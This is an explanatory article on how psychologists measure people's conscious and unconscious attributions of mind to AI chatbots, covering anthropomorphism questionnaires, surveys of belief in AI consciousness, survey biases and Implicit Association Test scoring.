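# Measuring What Users Unconsciously Believe About an AI System's Mind

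## What could it mean to believe unconsciously that an AI has a mind?

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human properties, including mental states, to something that is not human. People do this with pets and cars, as well as with AI chatbots, which reply in fluent everyday language and often refer to themselves as "I". Psychologists mostly study it with questionnaires, but many users tell researchers that a chatbot has no feelings and then thank it, confide in it or ask what it thinks. Some researchers conclude that these users hold beliefs about the chatbot's mind that they do not report, and try to detect those beliefs from response times, behaviour and the wording of messages.

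A user who believes, knowingly or not, that a chatbot thinks or cares may overtrust it, meaning they trust it more than its performance warrants. They may also defer to its advice instead of using their own judgement, or come to rely on it for comfort and company.

### An apology to a chatbot

A user might answer "not at all" when a researcher asks how far a chatbot can feel anything, then type "Sorry, my fault" to a chatbot that evening when she realises it has summarised a document she pasted by mistake. Moore (2026), in *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI*, reported that some Britons also apologise to it. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of how people react to different styles of chatbot feedback, one participant expressed both attitudes in a single sentence about a chatbot that challenged its users: "Even though it is a robot I don't want to disappoint it".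 Another participant found that the chatbot "had no intentions".

Several explanations fit the apology. The user may believe, without ever having thought about it, that the chatbot can be bothered by having its effort wasted. She may have apologised from habit, as people do when they walk into a chair. She may have reasons for courtesy that do not concern the machine; Regev (2026), in *Does Claude Feel The Whip?*, holds that the case for politeness to AI "has nothing to do with the AI". Or her view may shift with the situation. *Chatbot apologies* (2025), which deals with apologies from chatbots to users, points out that what a person concludes on reflection does not settle how they experience the exchange as it happens.

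The measurement problem is that researchers can observe the user's survey answer and her apology, which suggest different beliefs, but they cannot observe the belief itself. To say that she unconsciously believes the chatbot has a mind is to make three claims, and her typed "sorry" establishes none of them. The first is that her apology comes from some idea about the chatbot's mind rather than from manners. The second is that she takes this idea to be true, though theories of belief and pretence differ over what that requires. The third is that she does not know she has the idea.

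### Anthropomorphism and humanlikeness

A belief that a chatbot has a mind is in the user, not in the friendly tone or name that the chatbot's makers may have given it. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, argue that research on robots has long confused what designers build with what people make of it. They define humanlikeness as the degree to which a system contains elements that its designers intended to mimic human characteristics or behaviour, such as faces, voices and conversational conventions. Anthropomorphism is the psychological process by which an observer attributes human properties to the system, whether or not the designer intended it.

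They illustrate the difference with a robot that has eyes and a face and moves away when someone approaches. One onlooker may conclude that the robot is frightened, while another who sees the same movement may conclude that it is politely giving way. Someone who knows robot design may attribute neither fear nor manners to it, and see only eyes that a designer put there to make people comfortable.

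Crossing the design with the observer's response gives four outcomes, for which Phillips and de Visser supply names:

| | People attribute human qualities | People do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanlike design** | Aligned anthropomorphism | Humanlike design misalignment |
| **No humanlike design** | Emergent anthropomorphism | Appropriate non-human interpretation |

A driver who says the satnav is sulking shows emergent anthropomorphism. When a user treats a chatbot with a first name and a cheerful manner as a search box, that is misalignment. Most of a chatbot's humanlike design is in its language. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* lists emotional expressions, personalised viewpoints and displays of confidence among the cues that lead users to see a language model as humanlike. Adding such cues makes a chatbot's design more humanlike,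 but an experimenter still has to find out whether users attribute more human qualities to it as a result.

The design is also only one influence on whether users see a mind in an AI system. According to the psychological theory that Phillips and de Visser draw on, people anthropomorphise a thing more when it brings to mind what they know about themselves or other humans, when they badly want to understand and predict it, and when they lack social connection. Only the first depends much on how the thing looks or talks. An anxious or lonely user may therefore see more of a mind in a plain chatbot than a contented user sees in an elaborate one.

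### Which kind of mind?

Mind attribution is the part of anthropomorphism that concerns mental states and capacities, such as knowing, wanting or feeling. A user who calls a chatbot's voice youthful anthropomorphizes it without attributing a mental state to it.

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, derived that structure from 2,399 completed online surveys. The surveys included 13 characters, among them a frog, a family dog, a baby, an adult man and woman, God, the respondent and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey on mental capacities covered one of 18 capacities, such as feeling pain, and the respondent compared the characters on it in all 78 possible pairs, using a five-point scale. The researchers then calculated how each character rated on each capacity, and used factor analysis, a technique that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated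 ratings, to find which capacities rose and fell together across characters.

Respondents' ratings of the characters' mental capacities varied along two main dimensions. Experience, the capacity to feel, covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven others, and accounted for 88% of the variance. Agency, the capacity to think and plan, covered self-control, morality, memory, planning and three others, and accounted for 8%. Respondents rated God high in agency and low in experience. The two dimensions also correlated with different moral judgements. The more agency respondents attributed to a character, the more they thought it deserved punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience). The more experience they attributed to it, the more painful they would find it to harm that character (0.85, against 0.26 for agency).

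The distinction between experience and agency resolves part of the puzzle about the user who apologised. When she says that the chatbot has no feelings, she denies it experience. She can still ask what it thinks of her essay without contradicting herself, because that question presupposes agency at most. Her apology is harder to reconcile with her answer if she means it as consideration for someone who could be hurt. Asking users whether a chatbot is "conscious" does not separate the two dimensions well, because in Gray and colleagues' detailed results, consciousness was tied almost equally to experience (0.71) and agency (0.69).

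The study provides limited evidence of what people think about AI. Its only machine was the robot Kismet, and respondents read that it "perceives" social signals and delivers "his own signals" in return, which already implies that it has some mind. Respondents also only compared characters with each other, so they could rate the robot as less able to feel pain than a frog without saying whether it could feel any pain at all, which is usually what people want to know about a chatbot.

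Some people see intentions in engines, pets and weather all their lives, while others see them in one system on one evening. Phillips and de Visser therefore separate measures of a trait, a lasting tendency, from measures of a state, a reaction to a specific system. The Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, which has 30 items about technology, nature and animals, measures a trait. The Godspeed questionnaires, on which people rate one robot they have met, measure a state. If the apologising user scored high on a trait measure, researchers would learn about her general tendency but very little about what she makes of this chatbot. All seven instruments that Phillips and de Visser list for measuring anthropomorphism are questionnaires, so none would detect an attribution that she does not report.

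### Three meanings of "implicit"

Researchers who want to go beyond questionnaires often call their methods implicit. That word has several meanings, and much of the case for unconscious beliefs about AI depends on distinguishing them.

Calling a belief "unconscious" may describe the procedure used to measure it. With a direct measure, also called explicit or self-report, researchers ask people what they think. With an indirect measure, they infer it from speed, errors, behaviour or wording. According to *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research*, the only thing the many indirect measures in use have in common is that researchers infer people's evaluations from how they perform a task.

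"Implicit" may also describe a response, in which case it means automatic. An automatic response may be unintended, take little effort, resist control or escape awareness. In *Implicit?*, a review of how attitude researchers use the term, Corneille and Hütter (2020) stress that these features do not always occur together. For example, a user can type "thanks" without intending to and still know that she has typed it.

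Finally, it may describe a mental content of which the person is unaware. Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji had this in mind in 1995, when they defined implicit cognition through traces of past experience that people cannot identify, or identify wrongly, by introspection. Anyone who says that users unconsciously believe in a chatbot's mind needs "implicit" in this sense. (Corneille and Hütter discuss yet another usage, in which the word refers to simple associations in memory.)

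People can be aware of a belief that a researcher measures indirectly. *New Consumer Research Technology for Food Behaviour* treats how much and how fast people eat as implicit measures of how acceptable they find a food. A diner who clears the plate in four minutes has provided such a measurement, but still knows that the food was good. Similarly, suppose a researcher finds twenty apologies in each of two users' chat logs. If asked, one user would readily say that the chatbot has feelings and that she tries not to hurt them, while the other would deny that it has feelings. The count is an indirect measure for both users, and it cannot show which of them, if either, has a belief that she does not know about.

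A direct question doesn't guarantee a conscious process either. Greenwald and Banaji (2017), in *The Implicit Revolution*, describe a memory experiment in which people see the word "brawn" one day and complete the fragment "bra_ _" the next. If "brawn" comes to mind more often for them than for people who never saw it, the task has measured memory indirectly. They then consider an American student asked to name the first president of the United States. The question is direct, yet "George Washington" comes to mind with no more effort or insight into its origin than "brawn" did. They conclude that neither direct nor indirect measures give a pure reading of conscious or unconscious processes. They recommend using "implicit" to mean only "indirect", though they admit that they sometimes use it to mean "unconscious" themselves.

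Gawronski (2019) traces this lapse to two research traditions. In priming studies, researchers show people one stimulus and see how it affects their response to the next. Researchers in this tradition emphasised responses that people do not intend and cannot control, and made no claim about awareness. The Implicit Association Test (IAT), a sorting task in which researchers infer the strength of associations from differences in response time, grew out of research on memories that people cannot consciously recall. Researchers in both traditions called their measures implicit. Corneille and Hütter would drop the word from attitude research altogether, and "indirect" does have fewer misleading connotations.

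A person can be unaware of an attitude, of what caused it, or of how it affects her behavior. Gawronski and Corneille (2024) distinguish these three kinds of unawareness in *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects*, and find surprisingly little strong evidence for any of them. A user might know that a chatbot seems to her to have a mind, but not that its use of "I" produced this impression, or that the impression makes her more likely to follow its advice. Her belief about its mind would then be conscious, and she would be unaware only of its cause and effects.

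### What a measure has to show

Psychologists would judge a test for unspoken beliefs about chatbots by several standards, and the same test could meet one of them and fail another.

Reliability is how consistently a measure ranks the same people. A test has internal consistency if people who score high on one half also score high on the other, and test–retest reliability if those who score highest this week do so again next month. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, compare the IAT with blood pressure, which hypertension researchers routinely measure several times before drawing conclusions about one person. But a change in score isn't always an error, because a user may have learned how chatbots work between tests, and a good state measure should register that.

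Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects what researchers say it measures. A count of apologies in chat logs might be highly reliable, since people who apologise a lot one month probably do so the next. But if the same people apologise just as readily to strangers and to inanimate objects, the count measures their manners rather than their beliefs about the AI's mind. Questionnaires have this problem too. Phillips and de Visser note that the anthropomorphism scale in the Godspeed series mixes questions about what people attribute to a robot with questions about how humanlike it looks, so a more realistic face could raise a robot's score even if nobody attributes any more mind to it.

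Predictive validity is how well a score predicts a later or separate outcome. For example, users might take the test in January, then take a quiz in March where a chatbot sometimes recommends a wrong answer. If users with high January scores more often abandon a right answer on the chatbot's advice, the test predicts deference to the chatbot.

Incremental validity is what a measure adds once researchers already have another one. It is a harder standard, as some invented figures show. Say that a questionnaire correlates at 0.3 with how often users give in to wrong advice, and a response-time test at 0.2. The questionnaire alone accounts for 0.3², or 9%, of the variation between users. If the two scores correlate with each other at 0.5, then together they account for

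(0.3² + 0.2² − 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) ≈ 9.3%,

and the response-time test, which does predict the outcome, has added a third of a percentage point. If the two scores are unrelated, the joint figure is 13%, and the test has earned its place.

A test that greatly improves prediction may still not measure a belief. For example, the number of hours a user spends with a chatbot each night could well predict emotional reliance better than any test of mind attribution, but it wouldn't show what the user believes the chatbot is.

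## What do people say about AI minds when asked, and how far can the answers be trusted?

Most of what researchers know about how people see AI minds comes from asking them. *Implicit measures of anthropomorphism* notes that the majority of empirical work on anthropomorphism has used explicit reports. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, observes that research on whether people see AI as conscious has used only explicit reports. To show that users hold beliefs they do not report, researchers therefore first need to know what users do report. This is hard to establish, because survey estimates of the share of people who think that AI is or might be conscious range from 17% to 91%.

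### The main questionnaires

Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley (2010), in *Who Sees Human?*, introduced the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ) to measure how strongly a person tends to anthropomorphise. Fifteen of its 30 items ask how far animals, natural things and machines have a mind of their own, consciousness, free will, intentions or emotions. *Sound effects have only minor contribution to perceptions of anthropomorphism and animacy* quotes one of these items: "To what extent does the average computer have a mind of its own?" Respondents answer from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("very much"), and researchers add up the 15 answers for a total between 0 and 150.

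The other 15 items serve as a control. They ask about properties that need no mind, and *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* gives the example of how lethargic the average camera is. Someone who gives cameras high marks for lethargy may well give high marks to everything, and researchers can allow for that when they interpret the main score. In the same study the 15 main items had an alpha of 0.80. (Alpha is a common index of internal consistency, with a maximum of 1.)

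The IDAQ total is awkward for research on chatbots because it counts a belief that animals have emotions, which is reasonable, as much as a belief that computers do. The total also only weakly predicts how people react to a particular machine. In *"Cute Companion" or "Awful Thing"*, a study of robots as pets, IDAQ scores accounted for about 6% of the variation in how animate people found the robots. The questionnaire also predates today's chatbots and doesn't mention them. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) includes three items that would fill this gap, on how far conversational chatbots have minds of their own, intentions and emotions, but its respondents were language models.

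Each of the 24 items in the Godspeed questionnaires is a pair of opposites, such as "dead" and "alive", with a five-point scale between them. The items cover anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. The anthropomorphism items are fake/natural, machinelike/humanlike, unconscious/conscious, artificial/lifelike and moving rigidly/moving elegantly, according to *Godspeed scale* (2024), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, which catalogues questionnaires for research on human–robot interaction. The scales are fairly reliable, with alpha ranging from 0.74 to 0.86 across the four used in *Humans vs. Robots*, a study of how people follow pointing cues. But the database's expert reviewers found no test of validity in the paper that introduced the scales, whereas their entry on the *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025) records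 one.

Researchers who want more detail ask about many mental capacities separately. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues asked 470 US adults with little knowledge of AI to rate how capable language models are of 40 things, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"). They sorted the capacities into mind, heart and body, as an earlier study had. Ratings averaged 4.68 for mind (remembering, making choices), 2.63 for heart (pride, embarrassment) and 1.66 for body (hunger, tiredness). These averages can mislead because the earlier study's categories put "doing computations" under heart and "being conscious" under body, so a respondent who thinks a language model can only do sums still raises its score for heart.

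### Why the surveys disagree

Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 people in the United States for *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), an early and much-quoted study. The University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, describes the sample as stratified, meaning that the researchers filled quotas for different groups. Participants read a short description of ChatGPT and rated its capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100. They also rated other mental capacities, such as planning and feeling emotions, and said how often they used ChatGPT.

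A third of respondents chose 1, the lowest point, and the other 67% chose something higher. People who used ChatGPT more tended to give higher ratings. Colombatto concluded in the university's announcement that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality". Press headlines made similar claims, such as Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*.

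The follow-up suggests that conclusion is too strong. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) gave the same scale to 410 US adults in the summer of 2024, along with a task in which ChatGPT supposedly gave them advice. 43% chose 1, so 57% still attributed some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT. But the median rating was 6 out of 100, and the mean was 21.5. These figures imply that the people who chose more than 1 gave an average of about 37, well below the middle of the scale. This evidence suggests that most people doubt ChatGPT is conscious, though most don't rule it out.

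Two other studies counted answers in much the same way. In *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, 74% of 1,736 respondents in Poland attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT on the 1–100 scale. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) used a five-point scale for how likely it is that AI could experience consciousness. Eleven of its 123 respondents chose "completely unlikely", and the paper counts the other 112 as indicating that AI could be conscious "in some way".

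The lowest and newest figure comes from the Sentience Institute, a US nonprofit that studies attitudes to animals and AI. In November 2026, it surveyed 1,344 adults in the latest of five nationally representative polls. *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that about 17% think some current AIs are sentient.

| Survey | Respondents | Answer counted | Share |
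|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming | 300, US | ChatGPT's consciousness above 1 out of 100 | 67% |
| Colombatto and colleagues | 410, US | The same | 57% |
| *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* | 1,736, Poland | At least minimal consciousness, same scale | 74% |
| *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* | 123 | Likelihood that AI could be conscious above 1 out of 5 | 91% |
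| Sentience Institute | 1,344, US | Some current AIs are sentient | 17% |

One person could belong to the majority in every row. She might give ChatGPT 4 out of 100, choose 2 out of 5 because she can't rule out a conscious AI, and still not think any current AI is sentient. The questions also differ in content. Sentience usually means the capacity for good or bad experiences, such as pleasure and pain, and Peters points out that someone could be conscious of a white wall without finding it pleasant or unpleasant. The 17% is consistent with other opinion polls. According to the literature review in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), those polls suggest that most people don't believe current AI systems have subjective experience but don't rule it out for the future.

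Comparisons over time are safer than comparisons between surveys if the question stays the same. The Sentience Institute found 18% in 2021, so belief in sentient AI has not measurably changed while chatbots have become part of ordinary life. More people saw AI as having feelings in 2023 than in 2021, but by 2026 the figure had fallen back. These trends complicate the finding that heavier users attribute more consciousness to ChatGPT. If using a chatbot made people see a mind in it, the large growth in use since 2023 should have pushed the figures up. People who already see a mind in a chatbot may spend more time with it, or growing hostility to AI may have cancelled out the effect of use.

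### Loose words and mixed scales

A respondent who agrees that a chatbot "knows" the capital of Peru may mean that it has a belief about Peru, or only that it will give the right answer. People use the second sense when they say a thermostat knows how warm the room is. Indirect evidence suggests that respondents use mental words loosely. In the study by Colombatto and colleagues, participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 out of 100 for capacities such as memory, planning and knowing, but only 12 for emotions. The gap could mean that people see ChatGPT as an intellect without feelings. It could equally mean that "memory" and "planning" have a technical sense that doesn't imply a mind, while "resentment" has no such sense.

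Chatbot makers encourage the loose sense of "think". Many chatbots now display a short passage of "thinking" before they answer. In *Watching AI Think*, a study of how users respond to these displays, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) stress that the word does not imply human-like logic. A user who tells a researcher that the chatbot thinks may be repeating the word on the screen. Answers about whether a chatbot is "conscious" are also hard to interpret. Live Science reported that Colombatto and Fleming found that lay people do not understand phenomenal consciousness as a psychologist or neuroscientist would.

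One remedy is to offer people a mechanical description alongside the mental one. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022), in *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*, showed people pictures of a humanoid robot called iCub in everyday scenes. Each picture came with a mechanical sentence, such as "iCub is scanning the environment", and a mental one, such as "iCub is interested in the objects". The original version of the task has a single slider between the two sentences, so respondents can only agree more with one by agreeing less with the other. Spatola and colleagues instead had people rate each sentence separately, then subtracted the mechanical score from the mental one. Someone who finds both descriptions accurate therefore scores lower than someone who finds only the mental one accurate, even if they rate the mental sentence the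 same.

This doesn't remove the ambiguity, because "interested in" also has a loose sense. Researchers could also ask respondents to explain their answers, or follow "it knows" with a question that makes sense only if "knows" is meant literally, such as whether the chatbot would still know the answer if nobody ever asked. Concrete wording may help too. David, Stowe and colleagues (2025) wrote six simple statements about one particular object for *The 6-item specific object anthropomorphism scale* because they thought existing measures were too abstract for many children and adults.

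Another problem with the Godspeed scale is that it mixes appearance with mind. Only one of its five anthropomorphism items, unconscious/conscious, clearly concerns a mental capacity. Suppose a respondent gives a plain robot 1 for consciousness and 2 on the other four items, an average of 1.8. She then gives a model with realistic skin and smoother movements 1 for consciousness again, but 4 on the other items. The average nearly doubles, to 3.4, although she has not attributed any more mind to the second robot. If she were rating a text chatbot, which has no body, she would have to decide what "moving elegantly" means before she could answer.

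This is the easiest of the field's questionnaire problems to fix. Researchers can report the consciousness item separately, or measure appearance with an instrument made for it. Phillips and de Visser list one, the Perceived Humanness Index, whose six pairs of opposites concern only how humanlike a robot looks. Researchers could then test whether people who see a more humanlike robot also attribute more mind to it, instead of assuming so by combining the two in one score.

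### Answers at the lowest point

When 43% of respondents choose the lowest point on a scale, the headline figure depends largely on the cut-off. If every rating above 1 counts as an attribution of consciousness, a 2 counts the same as a 90, and someone who clicks at random on a 100-point scale has a 99% chance of being counted as attributing consciousness. Colombatto and colleagues guarded against careless answers by excluding 82 people who failed too many attention checks, but few surveys quoted in the press include details of how they did so.

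The scale also conflates how much experience respondents think ChatGPT has with how sure they are. Its ends are labelled "clearly does not have conscious experiences" and "clearly has conscious experiences". Someone who is certain that ChatGPT has a very faint inner life and someone who thinks there is a small chance that it has a rich one could both choose 10. Researchers could separate the two by asking whether ChatGPT has any experience, how sure the respondent is, and, only if the answer is yes, how much experience it has. They should also publish the whole distribution, as Colombatto and colleagues largely did.

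The 175 participants who chose 1 are the most interesting group for research on unspoken beliefs, but the scale doesn't show how they differ from one another. Some may have found the idea that ChatGPT is conscious absurd, while others may have chosen 1 after some hesitation. If any participants believed in ChatGPT's consciousness without knowing it, many of them would probably be in this group. Because their ratings are identical, a correlation between the ratings and a response-time test would reveal little about them. A researcher would have to compare their results on the response-time test and explain any differences without help from the questionnaire.

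### Opinions formed on the spot

Many people may never have considered whether a language model can feel embarrassed until a researcher asks them. They can still give a rating, but it will depend on what is in their minds at that moment. Chen and colleagues tested this by showing three groups of participants different videos, each under five minutes long, before asking for ratings. One video presented language models as machines that predict the next word, another as useful tools, and the third as companions, comparing a conversation with one to talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". A fourth group watched no video.

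The group that saw the companion video gave an average rating of 3.37 out of 7 across all 40 capacities, against 2.89 for the group that saw no video. Ratings after the machine and tool videos were close to those of the no-video group (2.80 and 2.90). The half-point shift is modest, but it took only a few minutes and extended to capacities the video had not covered. Colombatto and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people attributed more mental capacities to language models after seeing as few as three of their answers.

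The Sentience Institute questioned different people in each poll, so the steady 17% or 18% does not show that individuals have settled opinions. A tenth of the population could change its mind in each direction every year without changing the total. To find out how stable people's answers are, researchers would have to question the same people again some weeks later, and it would help to offer "I have never thought about it" as an answer. If a user makes up her denial on the spot, a later apology to the chatbot need not reveal an opposite, unconscious belief that she held all along, because she may have had no belief on the matter before the question.

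An earlier question can influence an answer, as a video can. Colombatto and colleagues gave half their participants the advice task first and the other half the mental state ratings first. Those who had already received advice labelled as ChatGPT's rated its consciousness at 24.2 on average, compared with 18.7 for those who had not. This difference was just significant by the conventional test (p = 0.045), but a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit a difference and no difference, slightly favoured no difference. The evidence for an order effect is therefore weak, although an effect of five or six points would be large compared with a median of 6. Randomising the order, as they did, takes no extra effort and stops such an effect from favouring one group, but it does not show which order gives the truer answer.

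### Saying what seems expected

A person who suspects that her chatbot has feelings may not want to admit it to a researcher, and there is probably real social pressure not to. Gault (2026), in *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*, reported that almost 70% of respondents to the Sentience Institute's 2026 survey agreed that most people who are important to them think robots and AIs cannot have feelings. This shows that many people would expect disagreement if they said AIs can have feelings, but not that anyone changes her answer as a result. Some respondents may also assume that their friends think as they do.

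People may also feel pressure to call a chatbot conscious. Peters describes "conformist affirmation", in which people do so because it seems appropriate, whether or not they believe it. Journalists often describe chatbots in psychological language, and respondents may regard consciousness as a compliment and prefer to grant it when in doubt. Others may affirm it to show loyalty to a community, such as a forum for fans of the companion chatbot Replika. Peters's analysis is conceptual and includes no data on how often this happens.

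The list experiment is a standard survey technique for measuring opinions that people are embarrassed to admit, and it would suit the belief that chatbots have feelings. Half the respondents see four unrelated statements about technology and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus "Some chatbots have feelings." Suppose the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.1. The difference implies that about 30% accept the fifth statement, although no individual has had to say so. If only 17% accept it when asked directly, reluctance to look naive would be a good explanation for the gap. The method needs large samples, and it estimates how many people hold the belief without identifying them. It also wouldn't reveal unconscious beliefs, only those that people know they hold but prefer to keep quiet about.

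Respondents may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, some people watched a film about caring AI companions and then answered 40 questions about feelings and thoughts, so they could easily have worked out the connection. But if participants were only trying to please the researchers, the film about word-predicting machines should have lowered the ratings, and it barely did. This is some evidence against that explanation, though participants may already have held the machine view. To test it properly, researchers could ask people at the end what they thought the study was about, and check whether those who guessed correctly account for the effect. They could also include control items, such as the IDAQ's question about whether a camera is lethargic, to distinguish people who see minds everywhere from people who agree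 with everything.

### Can a questionnaire capture "mindless" anthropomorphism?

All these repairs are meant to produce a more accurate report of what a person thinks. In *Anthropomorphism of computers: Is it mindful or mindless?* (2012), Youjeong Kim and S. Shyam Sundar instead used a questionnaire to investigate whether people who treat computers as human consciously think of the machine as like a person, or do so without reflection. They had participants use a website with or without a humanlike character, and measured the two possibilities with separate sets of items.

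Kim and Sundar measured mindful anthropomorphism by asking participants how humanlike, natural and lifelike the site was. They measured mindless anthropomorphism by asking how well the adjectives "likeable", "sociable", "friendly" and "personal" described it. The reasoning is that a participant asked whether a website is humanlike will notice what the question implies and say no, but if asked whether it is friendly, she may say yes without noticing that she has described it as she would a person. They concluded that people's tendency to treat computers as human is mindless.

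The idea is clever because it uses a direct question about friendliness to infer something the respondent was not asked. But the adjectives are also ordinarily used for things that aren't people. A friendly website may be easy to use, a personal one may remember the visitor's name, and people find songs and kitchens likeable. The Godspeed questionnaires also use the pair "unfriendly" and "friendly", but to measure likeability. If the same answer can indicate liking in one questionnaire and unreflective anthropomorphism in another, researchers cannot tell from the answer alone which it indicates.

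A high rating on "friendly" together with a low one on "humanlike" also doesn't demonstrate a lack of awareness. The two words mean different things, and a participant could defend both answers after careful thought. To show that the attribution was mindless, researchers would need evidence about how she arrived at it. They might ask her afterwards what she meant by "friendly", or see whether she lowers the rating when reminded that a website has no intentions towards her. If she keeps the rating and explains that the menus are clear, she never attributed a mind to the site. The case for a mindless attribution is stronger if she takes the rating back.

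The Anthropomorphism Questionnaire asks people directly about thoughts they have had but may not believe. One item, quoted in *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, asks whether they have wondered if their computer "deliberately runs more slowly after I have shouted at it". *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* contrasts such items, which aim at intuitive reactions to personal belongings, with the abstract reasoning about minds that the IDAQ requires. A computer owner can agree that the thought has crossed her mind and still deny that computers hold grudges. Her answers then record both her passing impression and her considered view, and neither need be unconscious. They cannot record impressions that she failed to notice or has since forgotten, which researchers hope to find by timing her responses.

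## How do response-time tests try to detect unspoken attributions of mind?

In a response-time test, a user does simple tasks quickly, such as deciding whether a word names an emotion or whether a silhouette is human. This gives her less time than a questionnaire would to consider what she ought to say about a chatbot's feelings. Researchers check whether a machine on the screen makes her slower, faster or less accurate. They reason that if her memory links "robot" closely with "fear", she will handle the two together easily, even if she would tell a researcher that robots feel nothing. Almost everyone who has built such a test has used robots, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to chatbots.

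### The Implicit Association Test, block by block

In an IAT, participants sort pictures and words with two keys, one under each hand. Roselli, Lapomarda and colleagues (2026), in *Culture and anthropomorphism towards robots in middle school students*, used a short version with five rounds, or blocks, which takes between five and ten minutes. With words about feeling, such as "joyful" and "numb", their procedure would run like this:

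| Block | Left key | Right key | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robots | Humans | 20 |
| 2 | Unfeeling words | Feeling words | 20 |
| 3 | Robots and unfeeling words | Humans and feeling words | 40 |
| 4 | Humans | Robots | 20 |
| 5 | Humans and unfeeling words | Robots and feeling words | 40 |

The first two blocks are practice. The participant sees one silhouette at a time and presses left for a robot or right for a human, then sorts words with the same two keys. In block 3, silhouettes and words appear in random order and she has to sort both. If she associates humans but not robots with feeling, this is fairly easy, because she can follow one rule and press right for anything she associates with feeling and left for everything else. Block 4 swaps the keys for robots and humans. In block 5, robots share a key with "joyful", so she has to remember separate rules for silhouettes and words,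 and she will probably slow down and make more mistakes.

Researchers summarise the difference between blocks 3 and 5 as a D score:

D = (mean time in block 5 − mean time in block 3) / standard deviation of all trials in the two blocks

Suppose a participant averages 850 milliseconds (ms) in block 5 and 700 ms in block 3, with a standard deviation of 300 ms. Her D score is (850 − 700) / 300 = 0.5. The positive sign means she was faster when robots shared a key with unfeeling words. Dividing by the standard deviation makes fast and slow people comparable, since slow people tend to have bigger differences in milliseconds. Someone who averages 1,300 ms and 1,000 ms, with a standard deviation of 600 ms, also gets 0.5.

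The D score depends on errors as well as speed. Roselli and colleagues removed responses faster than 300 ms or slower than 10 seconds, and replaced the time of each wrong answer with the block's mean plus 600 ms. If a participant makes four mistakes in the 40 trials of block 5, and her correct answers average 850 ms, the penalty raises her block mean to 910 ms. Roselli and colleagues describe the D score as ranging from −1 to +1, but the formula allows values from −2 to +2. If every answer took 700 ms in one block and 850 ms in the other, the standard deviation across both blocks would be 75 ms and D would be 2.

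### Why the score is only relative

A D score compares robots with humans, so it can't show whether a person thinks a robot has a mind. One participant might regard robots as empty machines, while another believes they feel a little and humans feel far more. Both will find it easier to sort feeling words with humans than with robots, and both could score 0.5. Likewise, a participant could score zero because she associates feeling equally with robots and humans, or because she associates it with neither.

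This is a serious limitation for research on unspoken beliefs. Suppose a user says her chatbot has no feelings but apologises to it. If she took an IAT with the categories "human" and "chatbot", a positive score would mean that she paired feeling words more easily with people than with the chatbot. That would be consistent with her denial, but also with a hidden belief that the chatbot feels something. Only a negative score would be surprising, and it would suggest that she associates feelings more with the chatbot than with people, a much stranger idea than the one researchers suspect her of holding. At best, the test could rank her against other users.

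Even the ranking of participants is ambiguous, because robots and humans swap keys at the same time. A participant with an unusually low score may associate feeling with robots more than most people do, or with humans less. She may also have sorted the items by how much they stood out. Roselli and colleagues cite an experiment by Rothermund and Wentura (2004) in which people associated insects with pleasant words when the opposite category consisted of made-up words. The participants are unlikely to have liked insects, so they may have grouped the made-up words with the unpleasant ones because both stood out. Robots might stand out from human silhouettes in the same way.

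### Mind words and robot silhouettes

In *Mind the Machines* (2022), Li, Terfurth and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test to measure the two dimensions of mind attribution, agency and experience. Their 53 participants sorted pictures of humans and humanoid robots together with words for high and low levels of each capacity. Testing the dimensions separately avoids averaging them into a single score for "mind".

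Roselli and colleagues gave their IAT to 85 Italian pupils aged 11 to 14 and got usable data from 72. They took the test's words from the anthropomorphism and animacy scales of the Godspeed questionnaires, so few of the words concern mental capacities, and some describe robots almost by definition. A pupil would quickly learn to sort "machinelike" and "artificial" with robots even if she were convinced that robots had minds.

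The study tested whether pupils' values predict how much they anthropomorphise robots. Pupils who cared more about order and tradition had lower D scores, which Roselli and colleagues interpret as more anthropomorphism. Pupils who cared more about success and status had higher scores. The values in the model explained about 14% of the variation in scores. The researchers had expected pupils who liked novelty to anthropomorphise more, and came up with their explanation for the traditional pupils afterwards. The result for success and status was only just significant (p = 0.04) in a model that tested six values at once. The researchers don't report the IAT's reliability, so it is unclear whether the same pupils would have scored low a week later.

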